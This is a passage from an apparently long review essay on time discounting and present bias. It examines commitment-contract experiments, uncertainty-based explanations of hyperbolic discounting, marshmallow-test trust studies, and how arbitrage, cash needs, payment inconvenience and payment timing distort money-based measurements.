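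Almost nobody behaved like this. Of the 161 students who completed the experiment, two-thirds wanted to hear the noise at once, and only 11 ranked the dates from latest to earliest. At the second session, the 90 who had not yet heard it ranked the remaining dates again. About half of them showed a reversal, either within the first session's answers or between sessions. Twenty had changed their plan. Thirteen of the 72 who had preferred the second session to the third now wanted to wait, and 7 of the 18 who had preferred the third now wanted to get it over with. If procrastination were the main cause, one would expect different proportions. In an auction for the right to revise their ranking, 38 percent of the 114 students who could bid offered money. Only 6 of the 114 fitted the discounting account in every respect.

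Casari and Dragone think uncertainty about how unpleasant the noise would be on a given day explains much of this. Dread could also make people want to listen at once, though a simple form of dread would not make them change their minds. But a wish to get the noise over with could hide a present bias toward putting it off. The experiment therefore shows that discounting is not the only influence on these choices, but it does not show that present bias is absent. About a quarter of the 114 students raised the penalty they would pay for refusing to listen, a mild form of commitment.

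*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) directly compares demand for postponing a decision with demand for committing to one early. Cofone offered people a 7-dollar coffee voucher if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink, or a 5-dollar voucher if they did not. In one group, 17 of 118 people gave up a dollar to postpone the decision until they had learned more about the website. In another, 12 of 120 gave up a dollar to commit to the private voucher straight away. Cofone concludes that uncertainty matters more than temptation in such decisions, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Everyone also knew that more information was coming, which gave them a reason to wait, and that no voucher would arrive for two weeks, which left little temptation to resist.

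### People who commit to opposite things

Accepting a commitment contract may not even mean that a person wants to change her behaviour. Carrera and colleagues asked 1,248 members of an American gym to choose between 80 dollars for certain and 80 dollars only if they came at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional option could never pay more, but 49 percent chose it. The share was 64 percent with a threshold of 8 visits and 32 percent with a threshold of 16. The researchers also offered members 80 dollars for coming fewer times than the threshold, and between 27 and 34 percent accepted. Nearly half of those who took a contract for more visits also took the one for fewer visits at the same threshold, and people who took either contract were more likely than others to take its opposite.

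Nobody can want to be pushed both above and below 12 visits at once. Only 3.5 percent of the members failed an attention check, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation. Carrera and colleagues suggest that people misjudge what such contracts are worth to them, or like to accept offers. These errors do not cancel out when researchers count acceptances. If 5 percent of people want a contract and 10 percent of all choices are mistakes, 14 percent will sign, and most of those who sign will not want it.

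In the later rounds, the researchers also showed a random half of the members a graph of their past visits and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. These members' forecasts became more realistic, and their demand for the contracts to exercise more fell by 8 percentage points. If people sign such contracts because they know their own weakness, demand should probably have risen instead.

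The example of the woman with the 8-dollar gym visits can explain it. Suppose a contract charges her a dollar, payable later, for every day she stays at home. If she thinks her beta is 0.8, she expects to pay on 28 percent of days. The few extra visits that the penalty prompts are worth less than 10 cents a day to her, so the contract leaves her about 18 cents a day worse off. If she learns that her beta is 0.6, she expects to pay on 46 percent of days, and the loss rises to about 29 cents. A more accurate view of her own bias therefore makes the contract less appealing to her. Among the gym members who wanted the 12-visit contract and got it, 35 percent missed the target.

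How much people would pay for an offer is more informative than whether they accept it. Carrera and colleagues asked the members how much guaranteed money they would give up for a bonus on every visit. A consistent person who expects to make about 13 visits should value a bonus of 1 dollar a visit at about 13 dollars. The members expected to make 12.92 visits on average with that bonus, but valued it at 18.30 dollars. Some of the excess may come from the appeal of any offer tied to exercise, so the researchers prefer a calculation that uses only increases in the bonus beyond the first dollar. It implies that members would pay 1.78 dollars for each extra future visit. The individual answers are noisy, and about a third of them imply a wish to exercise less, but errors in both directions tend to cancel out in an average. The information that lowered demand for the contracts raised this measure,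 as it should if it had made the members more aware of a present bias.

From the same data, Carrera and colleagues estimate an average beta of 0.55 and find that members believe theirs is 0.84. Without a bonus, members expected 11.5 visits in four weeks and made 7.2, and the lower figure depends on attributing this gap to present bias that they failed to foresee. Members may also expect too many visits because they forget how busy their weeks are, and to the extent that they do, the true beta is closer to 1. The 1.78 dollar figure does not have this weakness, because it is based on comparing what people would pay with what they expected to do, whether or not they were right.

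## The view that people discount for uncertainty

A person may take 100 dollars now over 110 in four weeks because she thinks the later payment might not come, even if she cares as much about next month as about today. Biologists and economists have long given this risk as the reason animals and people discount at all. Some of them now argue that it also explains why measured discount rates fall as delays lengthen.

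### From a known risk to an unknown one

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, imagine a blackbird waiting beside a bush for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may arrive first and eat everything. If the crows arrive at a constant hazard rate of h per day, the berries survive t days with probability e^(−ht), and a bird that wants as much food as possible should multiply the berries' calories by that probability. This is an exponential discount function, so a known, constant risk never produces a preference reversal.

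In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou considered an animal that does not know the hazard rate. It has to weight every possible rate by how likely that rate is to be the true one. Suppose its belief about h has the density (1/k)e^(−h/k), which has a mean of k and makes low hazards more likely than high ones. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, set out the average over all values of h from zero upwards, which takes three steps to work out:

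D(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−h/k) e^(−ht) dh

= (1/k) ∫ e^(−h(1/k + t)) dh

= (1/k) × 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

This is the hyperbolic discount function, with k now the average hazard rate. If k is 0.05 a week, the person behaves like the hyperbolic chooser described earlier, taking 100 dollars now over 110 in four weeks but preferring 110 in 30 weeks to 100 in 26. She makes both choices by multiplying each sum by the chance of receiving it, without any taste for immediacy.

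Said (2018) explains the intuition in *Hyperbolic discounting*. A deal that has survived 80 months was probably safe all along, so it will probably last until month 100 as well. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives the size of the effect. After t weeks without a loss, the expected hazard is k/(1 + kt). It starts at 5 percent a week and falls to 2.2 percent after 26 weeks and 1.4 percent after a year. The true hazard never changes, but the expected hazard falls because a dangerous promise would probably have failed by then.

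### Why the curve need not lead to broken plans

In January, the person in this example answers like a hyperbolic discounter, but in July she keeps to her plan. If neither payment has fallen through by week 26, the chance that the 110 will arrive in week 30 is D(30)/D(26), or 2.3/2.5. The 110 is therefore worth 101.2 to her, and she waits for it. Someone with hyperbolic preferences restarts the discount curve in July, values the 110 at 91.7 and takes the 100.

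Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves that a person who updates by Bayes's rule keeps her plans under a hazard of any shape, as long as her underlying taste for sooner over later is exponential. Survival to week 26 divides the value of both rewards by the same number, D(26), so it cannot change their ranking. Her measured impatience falls with delay if and only if the hazard she expects is falling. Omar Azfar had combined discounting from taste with discounting for hazard in 1999. If a person discounts at a constant rate r out of taste and also faces Sozou's unknown hazard, her total discount rate at delay t is r + k/(1 + kt), which falls towards r, and she still keeps her plans.

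Halevy also has a simpler example, in which some promises are always kept and others never are. Suppose 15 percent are never kept. In January, a person choosing between 100 dollars now and 110 dollars in four weeks values the later sum at 0.85 × 110 = 93.5 dollars, so she takes the 100. If the choice is between 100 dollars in week 26 and 110 in week 30, both sums are equally uncertain, so she plans to wait. When the 100 dollars becomes available in July, she knows that the promise is one that will be kept, and she waits. A researcher who had only her January answers would report a beta of 0.85.

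Experiments can test this explanation by asking people twice. Someone who discounts for uncertainty should violate stationarity and time invariance but be time consistent. Few of the economics students at the University of British Columbia gave that combination of answers. The choices people made by email on four Tuesdays fit the explanation better, because the share taking an immediate payment fell after the first week, as it should if people came to trust the payer. But the students who answered seven surveys over twelve weeks grew less patient, even as they gained experience with the researchers.

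The explanation also needs a risk that seems to shrink with time, and death is a poor candidate because mortality rises with age after childhood. Halevy replies that people do not know how frail they are, and that surviving gives them reason to think themselves robust. He cites surveys in which people judged their chance of reaching a given age fairly accurately but overestimated their chance of living on to an older one. In his model, if beliefs about frailty follow Sozou's exponential distribution, this learning outweighs ageing only when the risk of death a person initially expects exceeds the rate at which that risk grows. Adult mortality doubles roughly every eight years, or grows by about 9 percent a year, so a young adult would have to start out expecting an annual risk of death of more than about 9 percent, which is far too high. Broken promises are a more plausible risk, and Halevy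 himself treats an uncertain lifetime as a metaphor for them.

### When waiting brings bad news

None of this explains why people abandon plans. Dasgupta and Maskin take an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin. In February most people would rather spend seven hours on their taxes on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but as 1 April approaches they put the job off. The hazard here is the chance that they won't have to do the chore, perhaps because an accountant brother-in-law offers to do it. A hazard that falls over calendar time cannot explain the change of mind, because the risk between 1 and 15 April is the same whether people look ahead from February or from late March.

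Dasgupta and Maskin add that Sozou's model predicts the opposite of procrastination. The chore is still there in late March, so the taxpayer lowers her estimate of the hazard and should be more eager than before to finish early. This is true only if she failed to consider in February that she would learn something by April. If she allowed for it, her plan already reflects the lower hazard and, as Halevy proves, she does not change her mind.

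Their own explanation depends on uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. Suppose the blackbird can watch only one of two bushes. The raspberries have 100 calories and are due on day 3, while the blackberries have 140 and are due on day 6. Both have a 10 percent chance of ripening on each earlier day. If the blackberries don't ripen early, they are equally likely to ripen on day 6 or, after a cold spell, on day 12. The crows have a 10 percent chance of coming each day, so fruit that ripens n days from now is worth 0.9^n of its calories.

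| Situation (no crows so far) | Raspberries | Blackberries |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain dates, at the start | 75.4 | 80.1 |
| Uncertain dates, nothing ripe after one day | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| Uncertain dates, nothing ripe after two days | 90.0 | 86.6 |
| Fixed dates (days 3 and 6), at the start | 72.9 | 74.4 |
| Fixed dates (days 3 and 6), after two days | 90.0 | 91.9 |

If the dates are uncertain, the bird should start at the blackberry bush and move to the raspberries after two days. Each day without food brings both meals closer, which raises their value, but it also removes a chance of eating early. That loss is greater for the blackberries because they are the bigger meal.

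In the basic version of the model nothing arrives late, and early arrival has a constant probability q per unit of time. With a hazard rate of r, a reward V due at time T is then worth

V × [q(1 − e^(−rT))/r + (1 − qT)e^(−rT)].

If nothing has arrived by time t, T − t replaces T and q/(1 − qt) replaces q. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that if the two rewards are ever equally attractive before the smaller one is due, the larger is better until then and the smaller is better afterwards. They extend the proof to late arrivals and to chances that vary over time. The smaller, sooner reward must be at least as likely as the larger one to arrive at any given moment, but not so much more likely that this outweighs the difference in size.

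The bird that switches when dates are uncertain is right to do so, and would gain nothing from a device that held it to its first choice. Yet some pigeons use such devices. To explain this, Dasgupta and Maskin assume that an animal can see how large a reward is and when it is due, but not how much the date varies. Evolution can then give it only an urge that suits the average case. In a laboratory, where food arrives on a fixed schedule, the bird should stay with the blackberries throughout, as the last two rows of the table show. But it still feels the urge to switch on day 2 and does worse if it gives in, so it would benefit from a device that held it to its first choice.

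This result depends on fruit sometimes ripening late. If fruit sometimes ripened early but never late, any larger reward worth waiting for on a fixed date would be worth even more under uncertainty, so the bird would never feel an urge to leave it. If a bird did switch, its mistake would be its initial patience, because on a fixed schedule it would have done better to choose the raspberries from the start.

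Dasgupta and Maskin find support in how pigeons learn. In the experiments they review, few birds at first pecked the key that removed the later temptation. Most of those that came to use it regularly had often switched to the smaller reward in earlier rounds. One would expect this pattern if the birds had to discover that the reward times were fixed. But one would also expect it if they had an ordinary present bias and learned from missing larger rewards, so it is not evidence for one explanation over the other. The two economists admit that it is something of a puzzle why evolution did not give animals a way to turn off an urge that repeatedly leads them to choose badly.

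### Evidence that waiting depends on beliefs

In Sozou's model, an uneventful wait is encouraging because the reward has not been lost, whereas for the blackbird it is discouraging because the reward has not come. McGuire and Kable (2013), in *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification*, apply the idea that an uneventful wait can be discouraging to the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or get two by waiting until an adult returns.

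The child usually does not know how long the adult will be away. Suppose she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that he will return in 5 minutes and a 20 percent chance that he will take an hour. Her expected wait is 16 minutes. If he is not back after 5 minutes, she can expect to wait another 55. If a second marshmallow is worth 20 minutes of waiting to her, she should wait at first and then give up, even though her preferences have not changed and she judged the chances correctly. McGuire and Kable found that in several everyday settings, people predict a longer remaining delay the longer a wait has already lasted.

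They also reanalysed data from earlier marshmallow studies. If waiting wears down self-control, children should give in towards the middle or end of the period. Most of those who gave in did so within the first few minutes (Medical Xpress, 2013). This counts against the idea that willpower slowly runs out, but children who had little self-control to begin with would also give in early.

Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013), in *Rational snacking*, changed children's beliefs directly. They tested 28 children aged three to five, who first worked on an art project. An adult offered each child some worn crayons or, if the child would wait, a new set of art supplies. After two and a half minutes, the adult came back either with the new supplies or with an apology and the same worn crayons. The adult then did the same with stickers. Finally, the adult put a marshmallow in front of the child, promised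 two if it was still there later, and left for up to 15 minutes.

Children who had dealt with the reliable adult waited an average of 12 minutes and 2 seconds, and 9 of the 14 lasted the full time. The others waited an average of 3 minutes and 2 seconds, and only 1 of the 14 lasted the full time. In earlier studies, which gave children no such evidence about the adult's reliability, the average was about 6 minutes. Mood is an unlikely explanation for the difference, because the two groups smiled and fidgeted about equally at the start of the wait and looked equally content. The samples are small, but the gap is very large. Kidd and colleagues conclude that researchers have been too quick to attribute most of the variation in waiting times to self-control, though they don't claim it is irrelevant.

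Later experiments support the same conclusion. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* (2018) found that three- and four-year-olds waited an average of 734 of a possible 900 seconds. After an adult had failed to honour commitments, the average fell to 535 seconds if the outcomes had been bad and 394 if they had been good. Because children waited less even after good outcomes, the broken commitment itself seems to matter more than disappointment. *Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?* (2025) found that five- and six-year-olds whose treat depended on a partner also waited longer if the partner had promised to wait than if the partner had sounded unsure.

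All these experiments show that doubt makes children less patient. For doubt to produce hyperbolic discounting, people must also expect the risk per week to fall as time passes. Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, asked people how likely they were to receive delayed rewards, and found that the estimated probabilities fell hyperbolically with delay. But the participants had already made their choices about the rewards and were told to keep those choices in mind. Luhmann and Bixter (2014), in *Subjective Hazard Rates Rationalize "Irrational" Temporal Preferences*, point out that this procedure may have made the estimates match the choices.

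Luhmann and Bixter therefore asked students about situations unrelated to the laboratory, such as a free place on a college course or an item on sale in a department store. Students estimated, for example, how likely a place that had been free for a given number of weeks was to stay free for a few more. The average estimate rose from 0.48 for things that had lasted a short time to 0.53 for those that had lasted longest. Students whose answers implied a more sharply falling hazard also tended to depart further from exponential discounting when they chose between sums of money, with a correlation of 0.37 among 42 students. Sozou's explanation requires such a link, but this one is modest. The overall level of risk that students perceived did not predict their discount rates, which counts against the view that discounting is only a response to risk.

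### When the reward is supposed to be certain

One objection to this view is that many experimenters tell participants the delayed payment is certain, and the pattern still appears. Luhmann and Bixter reply that no experimenter can guarantee that a participant will live to collect. That is true, but a student's risk of dying within a few weeks is negligible. In Luhmann and Bixter's own experiment, people accepted a delayed and risky payment more often when they heard about the delay before the risk. They infer that the delay had already made people think of risk, so stating the risk changed little. But the order may have influenced people for some other reason.

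Participants may not believe the guarantee. But for doubt alone to explain the median answers in Thaler's 1981 survey, people would have to think that one in four such promises fails within a month, and 70 percent within a year. Few people who believed that would agree to work for a monthly wage. Doubt could still explain part of the discount, and a larger part where the measured rates are lower.

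Halevy argues instead that people learn from a lifetime of unreliable promises to treat the future as risky, and keep doing so even when told that a choice is certain. They may do this without thinking about risk. This would explain why guarantees have so little effect. If a person would agree on reflection that the money is safe, and takes the smaller sum only out of habit, the choice would also be a mistake and not just an artifact of measurement.

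It is also possible that risk explains how people came to have a taste for immediacy, but that they don't consider risk when they choose. Similarly, scarcity may explain why people evolved to like sugar, but they still enjoy it when food is plentiful.

It is still hard to explain through uncertainty alone why people restrict their own future choices. On this view, the rickshaw drivers in Chennai who chose to be paid only if sober must have been guarding against an urge to drink that they had learned from experience to distrust.

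## The view that money experiments measure interest rates, trust and inconvenience

Interest rates, inconvenience and doubt about whether a later payment will arrive can all lead someone to take a smaller sum now, even if they have no preference for immediate rewards. Because money can be saved, a person who wants to spend early can draw on savings and doesn't have to be paid early. In many experiments, the later payment was also harder to collect. If these factors explain people's answers, the hyperbolic pattern is an artifact of using money and tells us little about how people weigh today's pleasures against next month's.

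### Why patience might not matter

Someone offered 100 dollars today or 105 dollars in a year should take the 100 if she has a bank loan at 10 percent, however patient she is. Using it to pay off part of the loan saves her 110 dollars next year. A man with 100 dollars in an account that pays 3 percent should wait for the 105, even if he is impatient. If he wants to spend 100 dollars tonight, he can withdraw it from his account, which costs him 103 dollars next year, less than the 105 he will receive.

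Profiting from a gap between two interest rates in this way is called arbitrage. It depends on money being fungible, meaning that people can spend it at a different time from when they receive it. The argument also assumes that people can borrow or draw on savings, and that they think about their loans and accounts when they answer an experimenter's questions. If these assumptions hold, each person should choose whichever payment is worth more at the interest rate she faces. Her patience then affects when she spends the money, but not which payment she chooses.

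Maribeth Coller and Melonie Williams asked in 1999 what researchers could still learn from such answers. Suppose someone has no debts or savings, and can borrow at 10 percent and save at 3 percent. She should take the early money if waiting earns less than 3 percent and wait if it earns more than 10 percent. Her patience affects her choice only when waiting earns between 3 and 10 percent. If another person demands 15 percent to wait, the researcher cannot tell whether that is her discount rate or the interest rate she would pay on a loan.

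Cubitt and Read (2005), in *Can intertemporal choice experiments elicit time preferences for consumption?*, examine the difference between income, which researchers observe, and consumption, which they don't. Cohen and colleagues explain why this makes the problem worse than Coller and Williams thought. A woman might prefer 20 dollars' worth of extra consumption next month to 15 dollars' worth now, yet take 15 dollars now over 20 next month because she can spend half of the 15 now and half later. Suppose the value to her of spending a sum in one month is its square root, and she cares equally about both months. Spending 15 dollars now is worth 3.9 to her, spending 20 next month is worth 4.5, and spending 7.50 in each month is worth 5.5. She looks impatient even though she does not discount. A reply with the same title reports a direct test and concludes that preferences that would mislead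 researchers this way are implausible.

A payment from a laboratory would hardly change how much someone who plans ahead consumes today. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a 20-year-old who receives 100 dollars and spreads it over her life should spend about 5 dollars more a year, or roughly a penny a day. A student who cannot borrow but will start earning in two years should spend about 15 cents more a day until then. Present bias is supposed to apply to consumption, so it should hardly affect choices between payments that change consumption this little.

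If everyone chose between payments by comparing the interest rate on offer with the rates at their bank, people with similar bank accounts would switch at about the same row of a price list, at a rate close to what banks charge or pay. Unless they expected interest rates to change, they would switch at the same row whether the sooner payment came today or in six months, so their choices would show no hyperbolic pattern.

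Measured discount rates are far too high to reflect the interest rates people face. The answers Thaler collected implied an annual rate of 345 percent over one month. About a fifth of the students at the University of British Columbia turned down 10 percent more for waiting a week, which compounds to over 14,000 percent a year. Probably few of them were borrowing at that rate. *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2012) points out that when Coller and Williams explained to some participants how to profit from outside interest rates, those participants became only slightly more patient.

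### When arbitrage is easy

Andreoni, Gravert and colleagues (2018), in *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?*, designed an experiment to make arbitrage easy. They recruited 128 students in San Diego who all had accounts at the same bank, and made every payment by instant transfer. Each student divided up to 21 dollars between two dates four weeks apart, at interest rates from 0 to 28.5 percent over the four weeks. Some students chose when to receive money, and others chose when to pay money to the laboratory. The laboratory made other transfers to the students who paid, so that they could end up with as much as the first group.

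At zero interest, an arbitrageur should receive everything early or pay everything late. Among the students, 75 percent of those receiving money did this, but only 14 percent of those paying did. The two highest rates exceed 1,700 percent a year, yet students did not take full advantage of them in over a fifth of choices. About a third of the students made choices that fit arbitrage throughout. Whether people receive or pay should not matter to someone who cares only about interest, but this share was 46 percent in the usual kind of experiment, where people receive money, and 24 percent in one of the versions where they paid.

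So most people do not arbitrage even when it is easy. Andreoni and colleagues think that people bracket narrowly, judging the experiment's payments without considering the rest of their finances. People may enjoy receiving money much as they enjoy a treat, even if they spend it later. If so, choices about money do reflect a kind of time preference, but perhaps one about when to receive money rather than when to consume things.

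How people use the payments supports this distinction. Cohen and colleagues describe a study by Ernesto Reuben, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales in which some people took a cheque at once instead of a larger one two weeks later. More than half of them then waited over two weeks to cash it. They could have taken the larger cheque and spent the money just as soon. Perhaps they liked getting a cheque at once and then put off going to the bank, since people with high measured discount rates also procrastinated more in that study. But in nearly 90 percent of the studies that Cohen and colleagues surveyed, researchers assumed that people consume the money when they receive it.

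### Answers that reveal a need for cash

People who never save an experimenter's payments or borrow against them may still answer according to how badly they need cash. Dean and Sautmann (2020), in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, give the example of two people who each earn 3 units this week and 3 next week, and can borrow or save without interest. For both, the value of a little extra money in a given week is 1 divided by what they already spend that week. The first cares equally about both weeks and spends 3 in each. The second gives next week half as much weight as this week, so she borrows 1 and spends 4 this week and 2 next week.

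If we offer each of them a small payment, the first values it at 1/3 in either week. The second values it at 1/4 this week and at half of 1/2, which is also 1/4, next week. Neither has a reason to prefer the earlier payment, so a researcher would conclude that they are equally patient. Both have already adjusted their ordinary spending to the interest rate, so their answers reflect that rate even if they spend the payment the day it arrives.

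For many households, borrowing becomes more expensive as savings run out. A bad week then makes immediate money more valuable to them, so they give less patient answers. Dean and Sautmann gave price lists to the heads of 1,013 households in Bamako, Mali, during weekly visits. People were more patient when they had more savings or had received unexpected income. They were less patient in weeks when the household spent more, especially on emergencies and necessities. Cohen and colleagues review an American survey from 1972 to 1974 in which people also demanded less for waiting after their finances had improved.

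A need for cash can therefore make an individual look present-biased, as it may have for some of the students in British Columbia. Average present bias is harder to explain this way, because in any week some people are short of money and others are not. In Dean and Sautmann's model, limited credit makes people less patient when choosing between two future payments, since they want to guard against being short on the earlier date. If a population with stable finances is present-biased on average, a need for cash cannot be the explanation under this model. But finding no present bias on average would not show that people have none.

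Meier and Sprenger, in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, did not find that answers change with people's finances. They followed about 1,400 people for two years, and the overall pattern of choices stayed the same. Some individuals' answers did change, but when Meier and Sprenger compared the answers with tax records, they found no sign that finances explained why. Annual records might not show a household's emergency in a single week, though, so this result does not rule out the short-lived changes found in Mali.

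### How inconvenience imitates present bias

When an experimenter hands over today's payment in the laboratory but asks people to come back for a later one, the later payment is less convenient to collect. In *Present-bias, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and fixed costs*, Benhabib, Bisin and Schotter (2009) represent such an inconvenience as a fixed cost, b, of receiving any payment later. A sum y due after a delay t is then worth y × e^(−rt) − b now, where r is an ordinary discount rate.

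The bother of receiving a later payment can produce a static preference reversal in someone with no taste for immediacy. Suppose a woman does not discount at all but would pay 4 dollars to avoid that bother. She values 23 dollars next week at 19, so she takes 20 dollars now instead. If she chooses between 20 dollars in four weeks and 23 in five, both payments involve the same bother. They are worth 16 and 19 dollars to her, so she waits for the larger one.

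Doubt about the later payment has a similar effect, but it subtracts a percentage of the sum rather than a fixed amount. The table shows what a researcher would conclude about three people with a delta of 1.

| Why the person prefers money now | Value now of 20 dollars next week | Apparent beta | Value now of 100 dollars next week | Apparent beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias, with a beta of 0.9 | 18 | 0.90 | 90 | 0.90 |
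| A 10 percent chance that no later payment arrives | 18 | 0.90 | 90 | 0.90 |
| A cost of 4 dollars for any later payment | 16 | 0.80 | 96 | 0.96 |

A researcher can detect the fixed cost by varying the amounts, because its effect shrinks as the amounts grow. Varying the amounts does not help distinguish doubt about being paid from present bias.

Benhabib and colleagues asked 27 students at New York University how much money today would be as good as 10 to 100 dollars after delays of three days to six months. A fixed cost of about 4 dollars fitted their answers better than a beta that reduced every sum by the same proportion. The experimenters sent cheques to the students' campus mailboxes, so the students did not have to make a trip to collect later payments. The 4 dollars might instead reflect the effort of remembering a payment or worry about it. The researchers classify it as a form of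 present bias. If they are right, the bias strongly affects a choice about 20 dollars but hardly affects one about a pension.

A front-end delay is the simplest way to remove differences in inconvenience and trust from the comparison. If the sooner payment arrives in one month and the later in two, both require the same trip and much the same trust. But a researcher who uses only delayed payments can't measure beta, because it reduces the value of both by the same proportion.

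### Equal payments and divided budgets

To measure beta, researchers need to pay some people today without making that payment easier to get or to trust than a later one. Andreoni and Sprenger attempted this with 97 students who lived on campus at the University of California, San Diego. Every payment, including today's, was a personal cheque from Andreoni, delivered to the student's locked mailbox. A thank-you payment of 10 dollars came in two halves, one with each cheque, so nobody could save trouble by choosing a single date. The students addressed the envelopes and wrote the amounts and dates inside the flaps. They also got Andreoni's business card and a promise that he would have any missing payment delivered by hand. When asked, 97 percent said they trusted they would be paid.

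The experiment also dealt with a weakness of price lists. Researchers who assume linear utility, meaning that every dollar is equally useful, overestimate discount rates if each extra dollar is less useful than the one before. Suppose the usefulness of a sum is the sum raised to a power p, and a person is indifferent between x now and y in a year. Her yearly discount factor is then (x/y)^p, not x/y as linear utility implies.

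This error also exaggerates present bias. With p at 0.5, a researcher who assumes linear utility will estimate a beta of 0.90 for someone whose beta is really 0.95. But the assumption cannot create present bias by itself, because a beta of 1 is still estimated as 1.

In a Danish study, Steffen Andersen and colleagues estimated an average discount rate of 25.1 percent a year under linear utility and 10.1 percent after allowing for curvature, which they estimated from choices between gambles. Cheung (2016) points out in *Recent Developments in the Experimental Elicitation of Time Preference* that some designs assume utility is the same for risky and delayed payments. The correction also depends on people spending the payments soon after they arrive. Someone who spreads 100 dollars over several years hardly changes her spending on any day, so the hundredth dollar should be about as useful to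 her as the first.

Andreoni and Sprenger introduced a method, the convex time budget, that estimates curvature from the choices about time themselves. Instead of choosing one payment or the other, a person divides a budget between two dates. In one of their 45 questions, students had 100 tokens, each worth 16 cents today or 20 cents in five weeks. The best division satisfies

(sooner amount / later amount)^(1 − p) = 1 / (beta × D × (1 + r)),

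where D is ordinary discounting over the delay and r is the interest on offer. Beta drops out if the sooner date is not today. With p at 0.5, D at 0.95 and interest of 25 percent, someone without present bias puts 47 tokens on the sooner date, whether or not it is today. Someone with a beta of 0.9 also puts 47 on it if it lies in the future, but 52 if it is today. How strongly people respond to the interest rate reveals p.

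The students put about the same number of tokens on the sooner date whether it was today, a week away or five weeks away. The main estimate of beta was 1.004, which means no present bias, and the estimated discount rate was about 30 percent a year. The same students also showed little present bias on ordinary price lists, which suggests that the result had more to do with the careful payment arrangements than with the use of tokens. Much of the present bias in earlier money experiments may have arisen because payments made today were more convenient or trustworthy than later ones.

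Arbitrage could produce a similar result. People who cared only about interest would show no present bias and put all their tokens on one date, as the students did in about 70 percent of their choices. Cohen and colleagues note that Andreoni and Sprenger later acknowledged this possibility. But arbitrage cannot explain all of the students' choices. Apart from one question without interest, every budget offered at least 20 percent interest a year, so a student with ordinary savings should have put nearly everything on the later date.

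### Whether a few hours' delay removes the present

Andreoni and Sprenger concede that present bias may have gone undetected because students had to wait a few hours for a cheque to reach their mailboxes by the end of the working day. If experimenters hand over only the immediate payments on the spot, they may measure trust and convenience. They can avoid this by sending every payment the same way, but even a short delay may make participants treat an immediate payment as a later one and so hide present bias.

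Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020), in *How soon is now?*, made immediate payments quickly and by the same method as later ones. They recruited 494 adults from two informal settlements in Nairobi and paid them through M-Pesa, a Kenyan service that moves money between mobile phones. Everyone had received M-Pesa payments from the laboratory before and could turn them into cash at a shop across the street. In some sessions, payments due that day arrived by the time people left, and in others they arrived by six in the evening, at least four hours after the session. Later payments came at the same time of day as the first, so they were equally easy to collect.

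Each person divided 48 budgets of 400 or 600 shillings between an earlier and a later date, while a typical participant spent 146 shillings a day. Participants received between 10 and 300 percent more for money they allocated to the later date.

| When same-day money arrived | Share put on the sooner date if it was today | Share put on the sooner date if it was later | Estimated beta |
|---|---|---|---|
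| Right after the session | 47.7 percent | 44.9 percent | 0.902 to 0.924 |
| By the end of the day | 43.6 percent | 42.9 percent | 0.982 to 0.992 |

Balakrishnan and colleagues found a modest but clear present bias when people received the money immediately. When people had to wait until evening, they could not distinguish beta from 1. The difference between the two kinds of session was statistically significant.

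Arbitrage does not explain these choices. Among people with more than 1,000 shillings in the bank, only 13.8 percent always put everything on the later date when doing so at least doubled their money within weeks. A need for cash doesn't fit either, because people with savings were about as present-biased as people without, and those who expected to be short of money on the later date did not move more of the payment to it. It is also unclear why a shortage of cash would matter so much more at lunchtime than in the evening. Distrust doesn't seem to explain the choices, since 98 percent said they expected both payments on time.

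The comparison has some weaknesses. The end-of-day sessions were all in 2016, while the immediate ones were in both 2015 and 2016, so something else may have differed between the groups. Estimated beta was below 1 for 61 percent of people in the immediate sessions and 55 percent in the end-of-day sessions, a gap that chance could explain.

Other experiments give the result some support. Balakrishnan and colleagues compare eight studies that used convex time budgets with money. By their count, even the earliest payment might have come after a short delay in five of them. Only one of those five found present bias, and only before payday. The other three paid immediately. The Balakrishnan study and one with teenagers found substantial present bias, and the third found a little. Short payment delays may be one reason why a meta-analysis found no present bias for money.

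In the San Diego experiment with instant bank transfers, students who received money in the usual way showed no significant present bias. This seems to contradict the view, but the group was too small to settle the matter. Its estimated shift towards today was 9 percentage points with a standard error of 21, while a comparable estimate for Kenya was about 4 points. Andreoni and colleagues did find present bias across all versions of the experiment combined, and it was largest among students who received money first and then chose when to pay it back.

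Even if the Kenyan result is right, it is hard to see as a preference for consuming sooner. A budget of 400 shillings was nearly three days' spending, and few people would have used it up between lunch and six o'clock. They may have liked having the money in hand. They may also have felt safer choosing a payment due before they left the building, where they could complain if it didn't arrive. Making everyone wait until evening would remove the effect of both a small doubt of this kind and a real taste for immediate money.

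## The view that the curve comes from errors in judging intervals

Every wait in Thaler's 1981 survey began on the day people answered, so the ten-year payment was both further off than the one-month payment and at the end of a longer interval. Most studies of discounting share this design, so they cannot show whether people discount each month less because it lies far in the future or because they are judging many months at once. Daniel Read suspected that they were judging many months at once. If people respond too weakly to the length of an interval, their measured discount rate will fall as delays lengthen, even if the present has no special appeal for them.

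### Judging a period whole and in parts

A researcher can separate the two explanations by asking about a period as a whole and then in pieces. Suppose a woman answers questions about a one-year wait, its first six months and its last six months. In the exponential, hyperbolic and beta-delta models, her discount factor is D(6)/D(0) for the first half and D(12)/D(6) for the second. Multiplying them cancels D(6) and leaves D(12)/D(0), her factor for the whole year. A hyperbolic discounter is more patient about the second half than the first, but dividing the year does not change the total discount in any of these models.

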